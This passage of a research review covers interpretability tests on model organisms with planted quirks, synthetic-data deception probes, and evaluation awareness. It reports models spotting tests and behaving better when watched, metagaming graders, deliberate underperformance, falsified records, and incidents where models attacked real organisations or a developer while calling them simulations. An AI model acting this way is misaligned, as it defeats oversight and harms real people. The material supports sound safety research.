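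Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Comparing a narrowly finetuned model with the version from before chat training still revealed the narrow topic, even though the difference then included all the effects of chat training. Success on these model organisms is therefore weak evidence that a tool would find a behaviour a model learned from varied data.

### Sixty-one models with matched behaviour

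A tool might also do better on one organism than another because the behaviour is stronger in the first. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by training 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, so that models in the same group showed their quirk equally often. The quirks were stating false facts about cake baking, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. The base models were OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

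The training methods differed in the form of the data and in when training took place:

- **Transcripts.** The finished chat model trains on conversations that show the quirk.
- **Synthetic documents.** The finished model trains on documents that contain the quirk.
- **Preference pairs.** The finished model trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the one with the quirk more likely than the other. This is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO).
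- **Integrated training.** The researchers repeat the original model's own preference-training stage, after changing or adding less than 2.5% of its 378,301 answer pairs.

The first three methods each had two versions, one with an equal amount of unrelated data and one without. The integrated version brought the total to seven. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions matched. The cake models stated a false fact in about 30% of relevant answers, the Italian-food models showed their preference in about 12%, and the submarine models showed theirs in over 70%. Nearly all versions in a group were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one.

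They used four tools to look for the quirks. Two were steering and the logit lens, both applied to activation differences as in Minder and colleagues' experiments. The *Jacobian lens* corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, the two lenses compute

$$p_{\text{logit}} = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_\ell), \qquad p_{\text{Jacobian}} = \mathrm{softmax}(U J_\ell h_\ell),$$

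where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $U$ converts final activations into token scores, and $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer. The fourth tool, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.

Readability varied widely between training methods, even though the quirks were equally strong. For all three quirks, integrated training gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with activation oracles and steering. The ranking of the other methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Repeating the cake training with the data in a different order changed the results little, so chance in training doesn't explain the differences between methods.

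Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on transcripts that other models had written. This is *distillation*. Most of the teachers were the quirky models, and each student started from a different base model from its teacher's. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it much less often:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Oracle accuracy |
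|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Distillation from document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Distillation from DPO teachers | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style, which made the quirk easier to read. A student model trained on its teacher's ordinary answers may pick up the quirk without that style.

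Training data that was more artificial didn't always leave a clearer trace in the model. For the submarine quirk, models trained on data that a language model had generated from scratch were harder to interpret than models trained on data adapted from existing datasets. It isn't known which property of the data caused this.

Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirks either. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that it lowered the oracles' accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a much more consistent reduction, but they kept the number of synthetic documents fixed, so mixing could also weaken what the model learned. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the mixed models showed the quirk as often as the unmixed ones. Some of the earlier reduction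 may therefore have come from weaker learning, although the two groups also used different models and tools.

These models are small and their quirks are harmless. Integrated training changed only one late stage, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect. None of the 61 models acquired its quirk naturally, so the tools could perform differently on a released model. The low scores show that a high score on one kind of model organism can depend on how researchers made it.

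### Measuring how natural an organism is

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, asked whether side effects of training explain some of this variation. They compared each organism with its original model in four ways:

- **Knowledge**, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.
- **Chat quality**, measured by MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers.
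- **Natural reasoning.** A language model sees solutions to school mathematics problems and guesses whether the organism or the original wrote them. Accuracy of 50% means that it can't tell.
- **Natural activations.** Patchscope turns the activation difference on unrelated text into 20 tokens for each position, and a judge counts the share that relate to the planted behaviour.

They applied these measures to 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The results for some of the cake-baking models show that damage in one respect needn't come with damage in another:

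| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reasoning identified | Related tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.6% | 5.34 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Integrated DPO | 39.3% | 5.59 | 50.6% | 0% |
| Transcripts and chat data | 37.2% | 3.85 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Synthetic documents | 38.6% | 5.24 | 49.8% | 22.5% |
| Synthetic documents and web text | 38.5% | 5.15 | 53.8% | 25.2% |

Training on synthetic documents left the clearest trace in the model's activations, but the model still chatted and reasoned almost like the original. Training on transcripts mixed with chat data left no such trace, but it made the model much worse at conversation. Measuring only how often a model shows its quirk would miss both the trace and the decline in conversation.

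Wang and colleagues then ran two of the tools again and compared the results with these measures. The quirk was easier to find with the logit lens in models that had kept more of the original's abilities. The rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76, and the correlations with chat quality and natural reasoning were 0.61 and 0.58.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Szablewski and colleagues found that a more realistic training method tends to make quirks harder to read, whereas Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the original can be easier to read. Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the comparison separates tools that use the original model from tools that don't. The main results in *The Model Organism Lottery* come from activation differences, which require the original model. The correlation of 0.76 applies only when the logit lens reads the organism's activations by themselves:

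| Tool | Activations | Rank correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Difference from the original | −0.08 |
| Activation oracle | Organism alone | −0.31 |
| Logit lens | Difference from the original | 0.16 |
| Logit lens | Organism alone | 0.76 |

Only the last correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. How easy a model organism is to read can therefore depend on the tool. Among the submarine models, the integrated one had the highest MMLU score and also the strongest logit-lens reading when Wang and colleagues used its activations alone.

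The training method explains most of the correlation between MMLU scores and logit-lens readings. A randomly chosen DPO model has a higher MMLU score than a randomly chosen model trained on transcripts or documents 90% of the time, and a stronger logit-lens reading 96% of the time. With only 19 models in two clusters, the correlation can't show that preserving a model's knowledge makes its quirk easier to read with the logit lens, because DPO might do both independently.

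The relevant tokens also had low probabilities, totaling less than 0.1% even in the integrated submarine model. Some of these tokens, such as "ships", might appear in the original model's readings too. The correlation nearly vanished in readings of activation differences, which exclude what the two models have in common.

Wang and colleagues found a similar confound in another set of model organisms, which had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Interpretability tools recovered the rule more often from models with better MMLU and MT-Bench scores. An agent that saw only ten examples of the rule's inputs and outputs, and never used the model, also recovered the rule more often in those cases. Simpler rules were easier to guess and did less damage to the model, and the correlation between benchmark scores and rule recovery disappeared when they controlled for simplicity.

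To avoid this problem, the researchers retrained 80 of these models on the same rules using DPO and measured the changes. The logit lens results improved most in the models whose MMLU and MT-Bench scores improved most. Most of the other tools showed no reliable link with these scores. In a third collection of models, which gave biased answers to medical questions, the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. For a bias about race, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models with better medical accuracy, while for one about gender, it revealed less in models with better chat quality.

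The papers also give different advice about mixing in other data. Minder and colleagues recommend using as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, because this weakens the trace in the activations. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default. In their medical models, adding chats made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the chats' formatting. These models had almost no trace in their activations even without the chat data, so they didn't need mixing to weaken it.

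Wang and colleagues instead recommend DPO followed by averaging the organism's weights with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

In one medical model, the bias appeared as often at $q = 0.8$ as before averaging, and it fell below the required level only when $q$ was 0.6 or lower. As $q$ decreased, medical accuracy rose from 82% of the original model's level to 97%. Averaging makes the model organism more like the original model in every measured respect, but a model that acquired a bias naturally might differ from its predecessor in other ways.

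Preserving a model's abilities matters even more when the planted behaviour is to hide one of them. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) trains models to deliberately miss hard vulnerabilities while still reporting easy ones. None of these models could fully describe the hard vulnerabilities, partly because the original model couldn't reliably find them either. A tool that works may therefore fail to recover this knowledge because the model lacks it.

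### Probes trained on artificial examples

Probes raise a separate problem, because the model stays frozen and only the probe learns from synthetic data. Developers use probes to monitor models for behaviour such as deception, but they rarely have enough real examples. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the training data for these probes is almost always synthetic. If such a probe fails in use, the model may still represent the behaviour clearly, and the probe may have learned something else that the synthetic examples had in common.

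The number of examples a probe needs depends on what it detects. The paper measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths for probes that detect harmful or high-stakes conversations, but by as much as 0.21 for "instruction" probes. Instruction probes also lost more accuracy when the examples were real, so the difference isn't peculiar to synthetic text. The paper attributes the difference to the range of cases the examples have to cover.

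More training examples of the same kind may not improve a probe if they all share a misleading pattern. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains deception probes on role-played scenarios and tests them on reports about insider trading and on deliberate underperformance. Probes that do well on familiar data can be unreliable on new kinds of deception, apparently because they learn spurious correlations. The paper tries to remove these correlations by restricting the probe to a subset of the directions in the activations, but ranking the directions using either the training data or the new data didn't identify the right ones.

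The make-up of the training set also matters more than a probe's name might suggest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception, which differ mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers describe as deception detectors had effectively learned to detect lies. Another was trained on factual statements without chat formatting and could struggle in conversations.

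A small number of realistic examples can correct part of the mismatch. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes trained on synthetic conversations improved after further training on samples that stood in for real use, and then outperformed every language model prompted to do the same task. Even with 256 of these more realistic samples available, probes trained on both kinds of data did better than probes trained on the realistic samples alone.

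## Observations of released systems that meet artificial tests

Researchers plant a chosen behaviour in a model organism, but nobody knows in advance what a released model will do. So before release, developers look for bad behaviour by putting the model in artificial situations. They might give it an office job at an invented company, let it read emails about a plan to replace it, and see whether it deletes files to stop the plan. A scenario designed to give the model a chance to do something seriously wrong is called a *honeypot*.

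The results can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. Training might encourage it, because a model rewarded for good behaviour in artificial-looking scenarios could learn to behave well mainly in those scenarios. As with the shuffled and partly covered images, training that resembles the test could then inflate the score.

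There is strong evidence that models detect artificial tests, mixed evidence that detection changes their behaviour, and weak evidence that training on artificial scenarios causes the detection.

### How easily models recognise a test

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, collected transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and from several kinds of test, including exam questions, programming tasks and scenarios designed to detect deception. Another copy of GPT-5.2 labeled each transcript as a test or a real conversation. It correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of test, and mislabeled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the mislabeled conversations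 came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Small models depend even more on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked open models to explain their judgements. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with under 5 billion parameters, and about 60% of those given by the largest models tested, which had 12 to 14 billion. Most of the other reasons concerned the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark the model remembered.

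A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They looked at two groups of alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive behaviour. The model reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% of cases in one group and 26.8% in the other. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

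These counts miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Models can therefore become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often.

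Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether interpretability tools could detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained an open model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it judged that it was in a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. None of the tools they tried (linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles) reliably predicted the symbol from earlier activations. However, the symbol is an imperfect label for test recognition. In one condition it appeared in 99.7% of answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU but only 0.2% of answers to a set of honeypots, so it seems to mark exam questions more reliably than alignment tests.

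### Making tests more like real use

Williams and colleagues propose *simulated deployment* as an addition to ordinary tests. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts each kind of misbehaviour. On all three of their measures, rates of test recognition in simulated conversations were within 2.6 times the rates in real ones. This is expected because real users wrote the prompts, but it shows that the procedure itself adds few clues that the conversation is a test.

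The counts also serve as forecasts. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. The predicted rates were sometimes far off. One form of cheating, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. Simulation can also miss rare, severe failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million.

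Developers therefore still need artificial scenarios for rare and dangerous situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that can reveal that such a scenario is artificial: the *environment*, which includes the user's messages and the output of the model's tools, and the *task* itself.

To test the environment separately, the researchers summarised real sessions in which AISI staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They had a language model simulate sessions with the same tasks in a close imitation of Claude Code. When models had to pick the simulated session from a pair, the best was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. The models were much better at spotting simulated sessions that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the sensitive, high-stakes situation as their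 reason.

Souly and colleagues suggest that suspicion caused by the task may be partly unavoidable. It is also less of a problem if the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use. The same reasoning doesn't apply to suspicion caused by a clumsy environment, because real use doesn't contain the same mistakes.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found similar limits in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* when they gave the model that builds the tests real instructions, tool definitions and code. A judge then mistook the test for a real session in 32.8% of pairs, up from 4.6%. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would make this mistake in 50% of pairs. In a scenario where the tested model could prevent its own shutdown, the rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%, and then adding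 the real materials raised it to only 19.3%.

### Features for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most measurements of awareness use what a model writes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, also examines activations. Anthropic trained an SAE on a version from partway through *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and then compared how strongly each feature was active in an early version and in the finished model. The SAE worked about equally well on different versions, so the comparison avoids the problem of outdated dictionaries that Gupte and colleagues saw in models trained on their own output.

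Several features related to fake content grew during post-training. On the honeypots, the largest increase was in a feature Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content", which responds to false statements and invented terms. On blackmail scenarios, the largest increase was in a feature for machine-generated text. Features for fiction and for discussions of AI safety also grew. On randomly chosen pretraining documents, features barely changed.

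For the honeypots, Anthropic measured the features only while the model processed the prompt, so the increase can't be a response to the model's own statements about being in a test. But these honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so the increase could partly reflect familiarity with their style. The feature labels are also interpretations. A feature that responds to fraud and made-up words may help the model detect a test without representing the idea that the input is a test.

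### Does recognition change behaviour?

Anthropic suppressed these features by pushing the activations in the opposite direction at every token. It did the same with other features and with directions calculated from pairs of sentences, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The table gives the results for three tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions testing | Harmful actions, normal | Harmful actions, most effective suppression | Sonnet 4, normal |
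|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing each direction reduced mentions of testing, but most raised harmful actions to between 1% and 5% or left them at zero. Suppressing ten random features reduced the mentions less and caused no harmful actions. Since a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, this control makes general disruption a less likely explanation, although a push along a meaningful direction could still impair the model's reasoning more than a random one. In one example, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which it rarely does when it misbehaves naturally.

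Awareness therefore seems to explain some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on these tests, but probably not most of it. Even with the most effective suppression, the model did no worse than Sonnet 4. In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the strength of the features only weakly predicted which responses would be harmful. Anthropic points out that the effect doesn't require strategic deception, because noticing a test might remind a model of its ethical principles.

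Other evidence is mixed. When Kissane and colleagues made their coding tests more realistic, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before, but the tests were still easy to tell from real sessions. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which researchers edited statements about testing in a model's reasoning. The edits changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had small effects at most in another, which used open models.

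### Less honeypot training, similar awareness

Anthropic changed its training for Claude Opus 4.5, partly to reduce evaluation awareness. According to the model's system card, Anthropic removed training that it suspected of encouraging this awareness and used no prompts that resembled honeypots. Instead, it trained the model partly on chats in which a user faced a problem that had a convenient but unethical solution.

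Training Opus 4.5 without honeypots at first seemed to reduce how often it mentioned testing. Souly and colleagues found that a pre-release version did so in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But the rate rose during the rest of training, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 ended at a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's. So a model can reach that level without training on honeypots.

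Anthropic suspects that training the model to think about why a user might send a prompt contributed to its evaluation awareness, since one possible reason is to test it. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), a commentary on the system card, suggests that the model was reasoning about what earns reward, and that recognising a test helps with this. It also notes that Anthropic may have made other changes to reduce awareness besides removing honeypots.

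Suppressing awareness also had less effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. Harmful behaviour in automated audits rose modestly, but suppressing random features also raised it, though by less. Behaviour did not change on two of the three honeypot-style tests. Anthropic infers that awareness influences Opus 4.5 less than it did Sonnet 4.5. If so, the new training may have weakened the link between awareness and behaviour without making the model mention testing less. The comparison is rough because the directions and tests differed between the two models.

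In the next model, Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the system card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). In the card, Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real requests, and its test results would be less misleading.

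### Reasoning about the grader

Evidence from OpenAI also suggests that awareness of being tested can grow without training on honeypots. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) examined a stage of o3's training in which the model learned by reinforcement learning to solve difficult tasks, with no alignment scenarios. During this stage, the share of responses on alignment tests in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

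*Metagaming*, a broader category, is reasoning about how someone will score or monitor the model's actions when the scenario doesn't supply that information. For example, a model might wonder about hidden tests of its code without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. It can also guess wrongly what the grader wants. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning didn't cause the increase, because metagaming rose even in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

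Incentives seem to affect whether a model reasons more about evaluation as training progresses. In one test, the model learns that a score above a certain threshold will prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about evaluation increased during training in this version, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would prevent deployment.

Later training, including alignment training, had inconsistent effects:

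| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the last test started behaving well for better reasons or stopped writing about the grader. In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies.

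These results are evidence against the narrow claim that only training on honeypots teaches models to recognise tests. Artificial training could still play a broader role, because reinforcement-learning tasks with automatic graders are artificial too, and training on many of them can reward a model for learning how graders work.

A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Developers would train two copies of one model identically, except that only one would also train on honeypots, and then test both on scenarios that neither had seen. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's comparison does this. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in size and in much of their training. Comparing early and later versions of a model keeps the architecture the same, but it combines the effects of everything the model learned in between. Such observations can show that awareness rose, but they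 can't identify which part of training caused the increase.

### Real systems taken for simulations

Models can also treat real situations as artificial. The detector that Williams and colleagues used labelled about 99% of tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, the share of its positive answers that were correct would be only

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.99}{0.001\times 0.99+0.999\times 0.0538}\approx 0.018,$$

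or about 2%. The mistake does little harm if the model only becomes more careful. It is dangerous if the model concludes that its actions can't hurt anyone.

Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026, as Anthropic disclosed on July 30. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

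Anthropic's first explanation was that the set-up had failed and that Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* (2026). The forum post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* (2026) objected that this explanation gave too little weight to motivated reasoning, in which a model's goals shape its conclusions.

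In its September assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from an incident. The copies correctly interpreted 79% as signs of a real system, but during the incident, the model's reasoning had treated only 1% of the same evidence that way. Some of this gap may arise because a model asked to judge one clue will pay more attention to it than a model in the middle of a long task. But when Anthropic edited the transcript to make clear that the systems were real, the model still continued.

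### The investigation of Mythos 5

AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the internet access was deliberate in this case. During an exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the test, and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

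In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for AISI without internet access. They summarised the original transcript, as models do when a long task exceeds their memory, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some suggested, and others stated, that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 then either continued the task with simulated tools or answered direct questions.

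With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that continuing would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it continued in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often continued in situations where, when asked, they said continuing would harm real people.

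When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. In 90% of its responses, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, although 2026 was the actual year. Every reason the investigators classed as clearly invalid favoured a simulation. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern.

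Eight models then went through 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it might be more careful with real systems. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attacked, but they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Their lower attack rate could therefore reflect better alignment or better recognition of the test.

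Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They also suggest that alignment training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They describe their evidence about training as indirect, because they lacked details of the training process and couldn't run training experiments.

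A simpler possibility is that training on many simulated targets teaches a model to classify every target as simulated. The investigation doesn't test this, but researchers could by training matched models on different numbers of simulated exercises and giving them the same mixed evidence about a target. If the training causes the error, models with more of it should classify real targets as simulated even when they have no task to finish. If pressure to finish is the cause, the error should appear mainly when classifying a target as real would mean giving up the task.

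Either cause could make harmful behaviour harder to catch. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful actions in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says the situation is simulated. Models also say this in real use. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic.
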